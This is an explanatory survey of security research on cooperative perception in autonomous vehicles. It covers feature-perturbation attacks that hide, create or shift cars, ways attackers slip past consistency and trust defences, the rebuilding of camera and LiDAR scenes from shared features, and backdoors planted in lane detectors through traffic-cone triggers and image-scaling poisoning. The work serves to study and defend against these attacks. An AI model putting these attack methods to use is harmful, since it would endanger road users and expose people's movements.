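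Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, give two examples of such an attacker: an owner who manipulates traffic for personal gain, and an intruder who breaks into someone else's vehicle. Secure hardware could certify that the sender ran unmodified perception software, but Zhang and colleagues consider the added delay too long for real-time exchange. Certified software would also encode a false stop sign on a poster exactly as it encodes a real one.

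### A bounded change to the feature map

Malicious vehicle $m$ sends $F_m+\delta$ in place of its true feature map $F_m$. To cause as many errors as possible, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\Big(D\big(A(F_i,\dots,\Gamma_{m\to i}(F_m+\delta),\dots)\big),\,y\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct list of objects. To hide one particular car, the attacker instead lowers the decoder's confidence in every candidate box that overlaps it. To create a false car, the attacker raises the confidence of boxes at an empty spot. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change in feature values, so that the map will not fail a simple check for abnormal numbers.

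He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, measured how much a single malicious sender can reduce the average precision of a system called Where2comm, which was 91% without an attack. Projected gradient descent cut this to 4% but produced about 30 false objects per frame, which would be easy to notice. A stealthier attack, Pretend Benign, cut average precision to 37% with fewer than three false objects per frame, compared with about one normally.

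Where2comm saves bandwidth by sending only the regions that its model rates as informative for the receiver. Pretend Benign exploits this by concentrating its changes where the receiver is uncertain. The system is then likely to transmit the false features and weight them heavily in the fusion.

The attacker needs control of one participating vehicle with valid credentials, plus a copy of the perception model, which that vehicle normally contains. It has to send its own feature map before the other vehicles' current features arrive, so it uses those from the previous frame. Zhang and colleagues allow 50 milliseconds for the computation. Their attacker does not know how the victim tracks objects or plans its route. Most earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker received every message the victim did, but a distant vehicle may be in radio range of the victim and not of the victim's other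 partners.

### One grid cell and three vehicles

In a simplified example, the feature map is a single cell holding one number, and the decoder reports an object if the fused value exceeds 0.5. Two honest vehicles send 0.1 and 0.2 for an empty location, and an attacker sends 0.9. Averaging gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.4, so the receiver reports nothing, but taking the maximum gives 0.9, so it reports a false object.

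If there is a real car in the cell, averaging can hide it, while taking the maximum preserves it. Suppose the honest vehicles send 0.8 and 0.6 and the attacker sends 0. The average is 0.47, so the car is missed, but the maximum is 0.8, so it is still detected. The same trade-off arises when one vehicle combines its camera and radar, except that here one of the inputs comes from an unknown vehicle. Averaging also protects the empty cell only if the attacker's values are limited, because any value above 1.2 would push the average over the threshold.

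Real cells hold hundreds of numbers, and the decoder also uses the neighbouring cells, so the example doesn't show which rule is safer overall. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several rules with five vehicles, two of them malicious, under three gradient-based attacks. Without an attack, every rule gave an average precision of 78–81%. Under attack, it fell to 8–17% with averaging, 5–14% with summing, 26–34% with the maximum and 11–21% with two learned rules. The maximum did best, perhaps because an attacker cannot lower a value that an honest vehicle has sent. But a car using only its own sensors scored 56%, which is higher than any of the rules scored under attack.

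### How attention dilutes an attack, and how it can fail

Many recent systems fuse features by attention, which computes new weights at each location from the features themselves. In simplified form,

$$F_{\text{fused}}=\sum_j w_jF_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where the score $s_j$ measures how closely vehicle $j$'s features match the receiver's. A crude perturbation may match poorly. If the attacker in the empty cell gets a weight of 0.1 and the honest vehicles get 0.45 each, the fused value is 0.045 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.225, well below the plain average of 0.4. According to *From Threat to Trust*, earlier attacks needed unnaturally large perturbations to overcome this dilution.

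However, the weights depend partly on what the attacker sends. The same paper introduces SOMBRA, an attack that hides objects using a loss function that also rewards a larger weight for the malicious features. If that weight rises to 0.8 and the others fall to 0.1 each, the fused value becomes 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.75. SOMBRA succeeded in 99% of attempts with about 1% of the perturbation that earlier methods needed, even when the attacker could communicate only with the victim. As a transfer attack, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

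### Moving a car by half a metre

A car that vanishes or appears from nowhere is suspicious. In a May 2026 study of realistic scenarios, Zhang and colleagues instead slightly shifted the apparent position of a real car, hoping that the shift would lead the victim's own software to make a dangerous prediction.

Deleting the car and inserting a copy a metre away does not work well, because the two positions overlap and the changes conflict. Their attack, PosePert, proceeds as follows:

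1. It simulates the LiDAR points that the car would produce at the false position and encodes them as features.
2. It multiplies these features by a factor of up to 3, because honest vehicles still report the true position. In one example, the detected box overlapped the target by 31% without amplification and by 71% with a factor of 1.5. Factors above 2.5 began to distort the box.
3. A small neural network then corrects the features, using only what the attacker can observe.

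The whole computation takes 36 milliseconds on a server. When sender and receiver used different encoders and a shared feature format, the attack still moved the car to its target in 87.5% of cases.

In the driving scenarios, the attacker replans at each of three consecutive frames and never places the car more than half a metre from its true position. This small shift matters because tracking software estimates speed from changes in position. If a car seems to move half a metre sideways in 0.2 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is 2.5 metres per second. Over the two seconds the prediction covers, that speed would carry it 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. In the experiments, the median prediction error was roughly 3 to 5 metres.

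The danger-zone rates of 25 to 50% came from 102 scenarios in OPV2V, a simulated dataset. On 45 scenarios from V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings, the attack brought the predicted path within 3 metres of the victim in only 7 to 11% of cases. Part of the reason may be that the cars were already farther apart without an attack, when the closest predicted approach averaged about 7 metres in the real recordings and 4.6 metres in the simulated ones.

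The victim cannot react in either dataset, so the 75% rate of needless braking comes from 12 runs on clear roads in the CARLA driving simulator. In these runs, the attack made a car in the next lane appear shifted towards the victim's lane. The victim slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. The 40% rate of increased collision risk comes from ten runs in which a stopped car partly blocked the lane and the attack made it appear out of the way. When this worked, the victim braked with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision, compared with 2.6 seconds normally. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

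These runs show that the error can carry through tracking and prediction and affect braking. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in traffic, because speeds were low and the attacker was the victim's only partner, so no other honest vehicle contradicted it.

### Comparing what the vehicles detect

The most direct defence is to check whether the vehicles' detections agree. ROBOSAC fuses features from random subsets of partners and compares the result with what the receiver detects alone, until it finds a subset that agrees. Each check reruns part of the model. With five vehicles, Yu and colleagues counted an average of seven checks per frame and a maximum of 46.

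CAD, another defence, has vehicles exchange maps of which places are free, occupied or unknown, and looks for conflicts. A false object creates an obvious conflict if an honest vehicle can see that its place is empty, but a car shifted by half a metre does not, because most of its false outline overlaps the real car.

Zhang and colleagues set each defence's threshold so that it raised a false alarm in 5% of clean cases. At that rate, a defence that flagged cases at random would catch 5% of attacks. On the simulated data, CAD caught 47 to 73% of single-frame attacks that moved a car by 0.5 to 2 metres, but only 5 to 13% of the scenario attacks. Neither ROBOSAC nor MATE, which tracks how consistent each partner's detections have been over time, caught more than 5% of the single-frame attacks.

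### Measuring the distance between features

CP-Guard+ checks for malicious senders before fusion, which avoids decoding many trial combinations. It subtracts each partner's aligned feature map from the receiver's own and passes the difference to a neural network that classifies the partner as honest or malicious. An added training loss pulls the differences from honest partners into a tight cluster and pushes those from malicious partners away, to help the network detect unfamiliar attacks.

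Hu and colleagues trained and tested it on 9,000 frames from V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset. Malicious vehicles made up 18% of the participants on average and just over 30% at most. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, the system detected 97% of malicious maps and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of honest ones. They also compared it with ROBOSAC and with MADE, which combines a check on detections with a check on features. The table gives average precision under three attacks at that budget and the median speed on server hardware. Without an attack, the system's average precision was 79.9%.

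| Defence | One attacker | Two attackers | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 14.4% | – |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2% | 59.4% | 21 |
| MADE | 65.3% | 63.4% | 57 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9% | 68.2% | 70 |

CP-Guard+ was weaker against faint attacks that were not in its training data. When the fast gradient sign method was left out of training, the detector caught only 29% of maps altered by that method at a perturbation budget of 0.10. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against the detector. The subtraction also has an inherent difficulty, because it leaves the differences between honest vehicles as well as an attacker's changes, and honest vehicles share features because they see different things.

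Measures that cover the whole map are also weak against PosePert because the attack changes so little of it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it alters at most about 400 of the map's roughly 140,000 locations, or 0.3%. Their defence, PoseGuard, therefore compares features only inside the boxes of objects that could affect the car's driving, and only if the fused detection differs from what the car detects alone. PoseGuard takes less than 5 milliseconds and, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, caught 58 to 84% of scenario attacks on simulated data and about half of those on real recordings.

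PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification of the false features. A simpler form of the attack, without amplification, still moved the car to its target in 42 to 68% of single frames on simulated data, and PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15% of those attacks. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore accept a lower success rate to avoid detection.

### Trust weights and false agreement

A receiver can also reduce a suspicious partner's influence without excluding it. LUCIA, the defence proposed alongside SOMBRA, computes a trust score for each vehicle from the average distance between its features and the other vehicles', then uses the scores to adjust the attention weights. It stopped about 95% of targeted attempts to hide an object, with a three-hundredth of the computing overhead of an earlier defence. PosePert, however, lowered the average trust in the attacker only from 0.509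 to 0.494.

Average distance also becomes misleading when several attackers send similar features. In the empty grid cell, the attacker's 0.9 stands out because its average distance from the other two values is 0.75, compared with 0.45 and 0.40 for the honest values. If a second attacker also sends 0.9, each attacker's average distance drops to 0.50, while the honest vehicles' distances rise to 0.57 and 0.50. The attackers then look at least as trustworthy as the honest vehicles.

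GLST, published in July 2026, addresses such groups of stealthy attackers. It combines the overall distance with two other measures. One detects local deviations in places where the receiver is uncertain but its features are strong, and the other compares the spatial pattern of each partner's features with the receiver's own. With one Pretend Benign attacker, He and colleagues measured an average precision of 85% for LUCIA and 82% for GLST. With two attackers, average precision was 25% for LUCIA and 79% for GLST, and with four attackers it was 67% for GLST.

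The attackers in this test worked independently and did not try to raise their GLST scores. A coordinated group that knew the three measures would be a harder test. GLST also uses the receiver's own features as the reference, so it depends on those features being free of tampering.

### When no vehicle is trusted

That assumption fails if someone fires laser pulses at the receiver's LiDAR, so Yu and colleagues use the previous frame as the reference. Traffic changes little in the tenth of a second between frames. In their tests, the similarity between detections in consecutive frames was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

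Their method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference, divides the vehicles into two groups when an attack seems to be under way. It fuses each group's features separately and compares the two results with the last frame it accepted. A group passes if the similarity is high enough, and every vehicle in it gets credit. To estimate the number of attackers, the method treats the groups as if it had drawn them at random. If there are $k$ attackers, a random group contains none of them with probability of about $2^{-k}$. If a share $\eta$ of the checks turn out normal, the estimated number is

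$$m=\log_2\frac{1}{\eta}$$

For example, if a quarter of the checks are normal, the method estimates that there are two attackers. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn each vehicle's record of passes and failures into a probability that the vehicle is honest, and excludes the $m$ vehicles with the lowest probabilities. The grouping is only pseudo-random, because in each new frame the method puts the current suspects in one group and the remaining vehicles in the other.

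With five vehicles, of which 20 to 80% were malicious, this defense averaged 2.5 checks per frame and identified every attacker within about two to four frames. When 40% of the vehicles were malicious, it wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles. In a test with two attackers using projected gradient descent, it raised average precision from 17% to 69%, compared with 81% without an attack.

The estimate takes much longer to settle in larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, or about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds at ten frames a second. By then, the vehicles may have left the junction. The method also assumes that the first frame is correct, and it might never detect a half-metre shift because its similarity measure treats two boxes as the same object if they overlap enough.

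### An object that only one vehicle can see

Every comparison between vehicles needs at least two views of the same place. MVIG, an attack that Tao and colleagues described in February 2026, learns from the shared data which areas the honest vehicles see poorly and puts false objects there. It had the largest effect on the defence CAD, which stopped 83.5% of false objects from an earlier attack but only 32.0% of those from MVIG, a relative drop of 62%. Three other defences had stopped fewer than a fifth of the earlier false objects, and their rates changed little under MVIG. CAD did better with more honest vehicles, stopping 15% of the MVIG attacks when there was one and 36% when there were three.

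Suppose that the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 describe the space behind the parked lorry. The 0.9 could come from an honest van that can see the pedestrian, in which case the approaching car should brake, or from an attacker, in which case the space is empty. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no fusion rule can tell them apart. Averaging would miss a real pedestrian, and taking the maximum would accept a false one. A trust score based on distance would give the van the least weight even when it is the only vehicle that can see the pedestrian.

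Zhang and colleagues argue that false objects in blind spots have little effect because these areas tend to be far from the victim. In their example, the nearest error was more than 20 metres away, but that is a short distance at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian behind a lorry can be closer still. A car could weaken attacks on visible objects by ignoring features from other vehicles wherever its own sensors are good enough. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open problem to do this reliably without missing hidden objects.

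A roadside unit with a view behind the lorry could check the sender's features, unless the attacker controls that unit too. Without such a unit, the receiver can slow down until its own sensors can observe the area, or judge the sender by its past messages. A good record is weak evidence, though, because an attacker can send accurate features until a false one is useful.

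## Rebuilding a scene from features a vehicle shares

Sharing features also creates a privacy risk for an honest sender. To help another car detect the pedestrian behind the lorry, the van at the junction sends a feature map computed from its camera images. The receiver can also store the map and try to rebuild the images by feature inversion. The sender cannot notice this, because the receiver only processes data that it was meant to receive. Encrypting the radio link keeps out eavesdroppers but not the receiver, which has to decrypt the features to use them.

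### Searching for the image or training a decoder

One method is to search for an image whose features match the received ones, using gradients to adjust its pixels step by step. This requires white-box access to the encoder and a new search for every image. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran 1,500 rounds per search in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*.

The other method is to train a decoder, a network $g$ that turns features back into images. The attacker runs the encoder $h$ on many images $x_i$ and trains the decoder on the resulting pairs:

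$$\min_g\;\sum_i\lVert g(h(x_i))-x_i\rVert^2$$

This also works with black-box access, because the attacker needs only the encoder's outputs. Once trained, the decoder inverts new features in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues found that 4,096 training pairs were enough. A participant can collect more pairs on every drive, using the encoder and cameras in its own car.

### Why the attacker needs an image prior

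Because features discard detail, many different images can produce the same features. Features also often contain fewer numbers than the image. The feature map in CP-Guard+ has 262,144 numbers, while a single 512 by 512 pixel colour image has 786,432.

Suppose a feature is the average brightness of two neighbouring pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its value is 0.5. The pixels could be black and white, white and black, or both grey. If the first two cases are equally common in street images and the third is rare, the decoder above will still output two grey pixels, because the average of the possible pairs minimises the expected squared error. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason plain decoders produce blurred images.

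An image prior favours images that look natural. A simple prior penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise. A generative model trained on a large collection of photographs is a much stronger prior. It would produce a sharp edge instead of the grey pair, but which side it made black would be a guess.

### Measuring a reconstruction

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. Researchers often convert it to a peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

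$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

At 30 dB, the typical error is about 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and at 13 dB it is about 57. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a whole set of reconstructions with those of the originals. A low FID means that the set looks realistic, even if individual images don't match their originals.

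None of these measures directly shows whether someone could recognise what is in the image. In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, reconstructions from a plain decoder had a PSNR of 20.9 dB, and those from their own generative method had 20.8 dB. Yet CLIP, which was unconnected to the inverted encoder, classified the reconstruction the same way as the original for 24% of images with the plain decoder and 81% with the generative method.

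Other measures assess recognisable content. The supplement to *What Your Features Reveal* defines the object reconstruction rate as the share of objects detected in the original image that the same ordinary detector also finds in the reconstruction, with the same class and in roughly the same place. A second measure uses a vision-language model to describe both images and check whether the descriptions agree. In one example, the original showed people at a sports event wearing shirts with the logos of a university and an energy company. The description of the reconstruction included the shirt colours but no logos, and the model still rated the two descriptions as consistent. A high score can therefore mean that the general scene has leaked without the identifying details.

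### Vehicle type and colour from a top-down map

*Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested how much of a camera image a receiver could rebuild from shared bird's-eye-view features. The test used CoBEVT, a system in which several vehicles jointly label each part of a top-down map. The attacker is a participating car that receives another car's features. It trains a decoder to turn the top-down map back into the front camera's view, using pairs of images and features from the simulated dataset OPV2V. The training penalises both pixel errors and differences in the content that an image-recognition network detects.

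The study's examples show that a receiver could recover details such as a vehicle's type and colour. Wang and colleagues warn that criminals could use these details to track particular vehicles remotely, including police cars. They do not report how often the decoder got the type or colour right. The average scores were low, with a PSNR of 13.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.35, which means that much of the image was wrong even though some vehicles were recognisable.

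Their defence puts a small hiding network between the encoder and the radio. Training works as follows:

1. The hiding network transforms the feature map, using six layers that apply the same operations to every grid cell.
2. A reconstruction network tries to rebuild the camera image from the transformed map and learns to reduce its error, $L_{\text{rec}}$.
3. The hiding network learns to increase that error while keeping the error in the top-down map, $L_{\text{seg}}$, low. It minimises $L_{\text{seg}}-\lambda L_{\text{rec}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to privacy.
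4. The networks that fuse the features and label the map train at the same time, because the original versions cannot interpret the transformed features.

After training, vehicles share only the transformed maps. The table compares the results on OPV2V's validation set. Map accuracy is the overlap between predicted and correct areas divided by their combined area.

| Measure | Original features | Transformed features |
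|---|---|---|
| Map accuracy | 57.29% | 57.28% |
| SSIM of reconstruction | 0.352 | 0.347 |
| PSNR of reconstruction | 13.4 dB | 12.9 dB |
| FID of reconstruction | 281.5 | 378.1 |
| Processing time | 159 ms | 174 ms |

The defence barely reduced map accuracy, but the measured gain in privacy was also small. SSIM fell by 1.5%, and the PSNR figures correspond to a typical pixel error of about 54 brightness levels before and 58 after. FID rose by a third, and the published examples lose visible detail. But FID also rises when images look less natural, so the increase does not show whether a car's colour is still recognisable.

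The hiding network was also trained to defeat one particular reconstruction network. An attacker can wait until the hiding network is final, copy it from any participating car and train a new decoder against it for as long as necessary. Wang and colleagues report no test against a stronger decoder.

### Why empty space protects a LiDAR scan from ordinary inversion

Collaborative perception often uses LiDAR, whose features seemed harder to invert. A typical encoder divides the space around the car into small boxes called voxels. It stores the coordinates of the measured points in the voxels that contain any and fills the rest, which is most of them, with zeros. According to *ConcreTizer* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), researchers in an earlier study tried to recover the coordinates directly, failed, and took this as evidence that such features were safe to share.

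They attribute the failure to the method. A voxel containing (0, 0, 0) could be empty or hold a point at the origin of the coordinate system, and a decoder that predicts coordinates cannot distinguish the two. Suppose that, given the features, a voxel has a 5% chance of containing a point 20 metres from the origin and a 95% chance of being empty. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.05 × 20 = 1 metre from the origin. The decoder therefore creates points in empty voxels and pulls real points towards the origin. Deeper layers make this worse because each convolution spreads information from occupied voxels into their empty neighbours.

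ConcreTizer instead predicts whether each voxel contains a point. If the answer is yes, it places one at the voxel's centre, which cannot be far off because the voxels are small. Since empty voxels greatly outnumber occupied ones, training uses a loss that gives less weight to easy cases:

$$L=-\alpha_t(1-p_t)^\gamma\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer, $\gamma$ sets how strongly easy cases are discounted, and $\alpha_t$ balances the two classes.

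The method also inverts the encoder in stages, one for each step where the encoder reduces the grid's resolution. After each stage, it deletes the values in voxels it classifies as empty, so false points cannot keep spreading. Two to four stages worked best. With ten, errors accumulated and the result was worse than with a single stage.

Kim and colleagues tested this on real driving scenes, 3,769 from the KITTI dataset and 3,999 from Waymo's. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 if every restored point is close to an original point and every original point is close to a restored one. At the deepest of the encoder's 12 layers, the coordinate method scored 0.13 on KITTI, a generative LiDAR model scored 0.82 and ConcreTizer scored 0.92. On Waymo's data, the scores were 0.44, 0.88 and 0.93.

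Standard object detectors reached 76 to 87% of their normal accuracy on restored KITTI scenes and 63 to 76% on restored Waymo scenes, so the shapes of many cars remained recognizable. The detectors found nothing in scenes restored by the coordinate method. The attack needs the encoder's parameters, which carmakers could try to keep secret, but a receiver that runs the same encoder already has them.

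### Noise, adversarial training and sharing less

A vehicle can add random noise to the features it shares, or alter its measurements before encoding them. Both made ConcreTizer's reconstructions less accurate, but they also made the detector worse. Keeping only a quarter of the LiDAR points cut the detector's average precision from 82% to 63% and increased the average distance between restored and original points by 76%. Rotating the scan by one degree cut average precision to 38% and increased the distance by 47%. Rotation gives less protection than the 47% increase suggests, because a scene turned by one degree still contains the same cars and people.

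**Adversarially trained encoders.** These encoders learn to perform their task while preventing a decoder, trained alongside them, from rebuilding the scene. Wang and colleagues' hiding network is one example. This method usually reduces accuracy less than adding noise does for the same protection, but the protection depends on how good that decoder is.

**Conditional entropy.** Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, look for a limit that applies to every decoder. Conditional entropy, written $H(x|z)$, measures how uncertain the image $x$ remains once the attacker has the features $z$. Consider a single pixel whose value, given the features, still varies with variance $v$. The best guess is the mean, and its expected squared error is $v$. Among all distributions with this variance, the bell-shaped Gaussian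 has the highest entropy, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e v)$, so a given entropy implies a minimum variance. For an image with $d$ values, the same reasoning gives

$$\text{MSE}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2H(x|z)}{d}\Big)$$

Entropy is too hard to compute for a real encoder, so Xia and colleagues estimate a bound on it. They add Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_p$ to the features and describe the features as $k$ clusters, where cluster $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of the samples and has covariance $\Sigma_j$. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

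$$L_C=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\Big(-\log\pi_j+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_j+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\Big)$$

The second term penalises variation within a cluster that is large relative to the noise. For a single feature with a within-cluster variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.01, the term is ½ log 5, or 0.80. If training reduces the within-cluster variance to 0.01, the term falls to ½ log 2, or 0.35. Images in the same cluster then have nearly the same features, and the noise hides most of the remaining differences. The clusters can stay far apart, so the model can still do its task.

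Xia and colleagues added this penalty to existing defences and attacked the combined defences using decoders with full access to the encoder and the training data. The table shows their results for recognising people in FaceScrub, a face dataset. A higher reconstruction error means better privacy. Every defence in the table also limits the encoder to eight feature channels.

| Defence | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Accuracy with entropy penalty | Error with entropy penalty |
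|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 0.0011 | – | – |
| Eight channels only | 85.1% | 0.0025 | 85.0% | 0.0035 |
| Randomly dropped features | 79.3% | 0.0052 | 79.2% | 0.0074 |
| Noise, with training to limit leakage | 82.1% | 0.0052 | 82.0% | 0.0075 |
| Adversarially trained encoder | 79.6% | 0.0112 | 79.5% | 0.0148 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 80.1% | 0.0155 | 80.3% | 0.0211 |

The penalty increased the error by 32 to 44% with almost no further loss of accuracy. Most of the loss came from the defences to which the researchers added the penalty. On two datasets of everyday objects, the average increase in error was smaller, at 13% and 18%.

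The theorem guarantees less in practice than it may seem to. The entropy of images in general is unknown, so the method can show that one encoder is safer than another but cannot guarantee a particular error. The bound also applies to the error averaged over all pixels, so a face or number plate, which takes up a tiny part of a street image, could be identifiable even if the average error were large. Xia and colleagues used small images that each belonged to one class, and a feature map of a street with many objects would not divide as neatly into clusters.

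A vehicle can share only its detections, a list of boxes and classes that contains no colours or textures to rebuild. But the list also omits faint objects, and *Privacy-Preserving V2X Collaborative Perception Integrating Unknown Collaborators* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as sensitive to positioning errors and delays. The paper calls its own system "privacy-preserving" because it doesn't require training all vehicles' models together. That system still shares features, so it does not by itself prevent inversion.

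In principle, a receiver could process encrypted features without decrypting them. Zhang and colleagues cite one method that takes 37 seconds with a standard image network and another that takes 300 seconds with a network of only five layers. Both are far too slow for real-time exchange between vehicles.

### How weak decoders made defences look strong

In *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022), Yang, Li and colleagues tested three defenses against an attacker who adapted to them: adversarial training, adding noise and randomly dropping features. They suspected that the defended features still contained much of the image, but in a form that an ordinary decoder could not use.

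Their attacker first trains a similar encoder without any defence, then runs the same images through both encoders and trains a second network to convert the defended features into undefended ones. A decoder trained together with this network rebuilds the image from the converted features. The attacker needs only black-box access to the defended encoder, but must have images similar to its training data. The method improved reconstruction by up to 74.2% over the ordinary attack, which suggests that defences had looked stronger in earlier tests partly because the decoder was weak.

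Diffusion models, the type of image generator behind DiffSign's posters, have since given attackers a much stronger prior. Zhang and colleagues search over the generator's random starting values instead of over pixels, so every candidate is a fairly natural image. The generator produces an image, the encoder computes its features, and the attack uses the gradient to adjust the starting values. For features from layer 36 of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, searching over pixels gave an average SSIM of 0.09, while searching with the diffusion model gave 0.88. A trained black-box version reached 0.67.

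The researchers also rebuilt four consecutive video frames together, assuming that they were similar, and SSIM rose by an average of 0.39. A car that shares features many times a second supplies such a sequence, although a fast-changing street may be harder to rebuild than their clips of single objects. The attacker can also use a text prompt to describe what it already knows. For very deep features of images with simple backgrounds, a prompt such as "snow" raised SSIM from 0.03 to 0.54. A more specific prompt about a yellow pickup did not help when the generator produced a vehicle that looked different from the real one.

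Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, made such attacks fast enough to use on a stream of data. Their method, FIA-Flow, first converts the features into a rough version of the image in a generator's compressed format, then corrects it in one step. It needs only black-box access and at most 4,096 training pairs. Their tests again show how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attack. The researchers measured how often a classifier could name the main object in images reconstructed from an early layer of ResNet-50. With an older search method, a defence based on noise cut the rate from 61% to 27%. With FIA-Flow, the same defence cut it only from 71% to 62%.

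Deeper features leaked less. The classifier was right for only 24% of FIA-Flow's reconstructions from a deeper layer of YOLO11n, a small object detector. But Zhang and colleagues found that leakage depends on how far through the network the features come from, so the number of layers alone is a poor guide. They also found that CLIP's encoder, which learns to support many tasks, was easier to invert than a classifier at the same depth. A carmaker that shares features from a general-purpose encoder may therefore reveal more.

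Perera and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, first predicts the likely image and which parts of it the features leave uncertain. It then generates the missing detail, using the features as a guide throughout. To test how useful the reconstructions were, they had a separate model outline the objects in them. It scored 66% on reconstructions from ordinary features and 60% after DISCO, a defence that removes sensitive feature channels. Heavy JPEG compression of the features lowered the score to 38% and reduced the original classifier's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for DISCO.

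Strong compression may be a useful first defence, since vehicles have to save bandwidth anyway. But these experiments used ordinary photographs and features that, unlike top-down features, keep the layout of the image. No one has yet published a comparable diffusion attack on the system that Wang and colleagues tested.

### What the receiver learns about other people

A nearby car can record much of what a reconstructed street image shows with its own camera, in far better quality. The reconstruction adds information about places the receiver cannot see, such as the pavement behind the parked lorry or a side street it never enters. At the junction, the approaching car might see the pedestrian two seconds later anyway. But a fixed receiver that stored features from every passing vehicle could build up a record of a whole neighbourhood, including people who had never agreed to share anything.

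No defence can hide all of this without making the shared data useless, because the van sends the features to show that a pedestrian is at a certain place at a certain time. A defence can only try to remove details the task does not need, such as the colour of a coat or the writing on a van.

Type and colour do not normally identify a vehicle, since a town may have hundreds of white vans, but they can be enough for someone who already knows what to look for. If one person drives the only yellow pickup in a village, a reconstruction showing a yellow pickup outside a clinic suggests that person's car was there. Repeated overnight sightings at one address would narrow the possible vehicles even for a common model.

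None of these experiments shows that a receiver can read a number plate or recognise a stranger's face from the features vehicles share. Either would be a much more serious leak. Wang and colleagues recover type and colour, Kim and colleagues recover shapes without colour, and the sharpest reconstructions come from other kinds of image. Kim and colleagues cite research on recognising people from three-dimensional points, but did not try this on their restored scenes.

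Such a test is more important for generative attacks, because a diffusion model can produce a sharp number plate even if the features contain no trace of the characters. An attacker can generate several images from the same features and check which details change, but a detail that stays the same may still come from the generator's learned biases. Anyone who trusted an invented plate could follow or accuse the owner of a different car.

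## Backdoors in camera models, from traffic cones to laser light

The attacks so far all targeted honestly trained models. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose almost anything as the trigger, including objects that would not stand out on a road. *BadNets* (2017) used a square sticker to trigger a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 American images. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used two traffic cones. Researchers have since used light as a trigger and attacked models that combine sensors, as well as models that predict or describe what happens on the road.

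### Two cones beside a lane line

The trigger is a pair of traffic cones in the adjacent lane near the boundary, one upright and the other on its side next to it. Cones are common on roads, but Han and colleagues did not find this arrangement in the usual traffic datasets, so the backdoor should rarely be triggered by accident. The attacker poisons training images by pasting in two cones at the right size and position for the camera, then triggers the backdoor on the road with two real cones.

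A lane model outputs points along each lane boundary, so the attacker has to teach it false lines instead of a false class. In the poison-annotation attack, the attacker redraws the annotated boundary beside the cones so that it bends into the next lane. During ordinary training, the model then learns to associate the cones with the bend. But anyone who looks at the image with its annotation can notice that the line is wrong.

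The clean-annotation attack avoids this by exploiting image scaling. Before training, software shrinks each image to the size the model accepts, for example from 1280 × 720 pixels to 320 × 180. The simplest scaling method keeps one pixel from every block of 4 × 4, so about 6% of the original pixels determine the whole small image. An attacker who changes only those pixels can make the small image show a different scene, while the large one still looks almost normal. Most lane models use scaling methods that blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to compute the changes:

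$$\min_{s^*}\;\lVert s^*-s_0\rVert_2+\lVert \text{scale}(s^*)-s_1^t\rVert_2$$

Here $s_0$ is a photograph of a road that bends right, and $s_1^t$ is a small image of a road that bends left, with the cones added. At full size, the result $s^*$ looks like $s_0$, with no cones and an annotation that correctly shows a right bend. After scaling, it becomes the left bend with cones, but the annotation still shows a right bend.

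The attacker needs to know the scaling method. Of the 21 open-source lane models that Han and colleagues examined, 20 used one of two methods from one of two software libraries, so an attacker could prepare poisoned images for each combination. A carmaker could detect the attack by inspecting the images after scaling. Han and colleagues think such an inspection is unlikely because scaling and training usually run as one process, but saving a sample of the scaled images would be easy.

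### Four lane models and two vehicles

The researchers trained four types of lane model on TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 annotated training images. For the poison-annotation attack, they altered 20 to 100 of these images (0.6 to 2.8%). For the clean-annotation attack, they prepared poisoned images from 100 left bends and 100 right bends.

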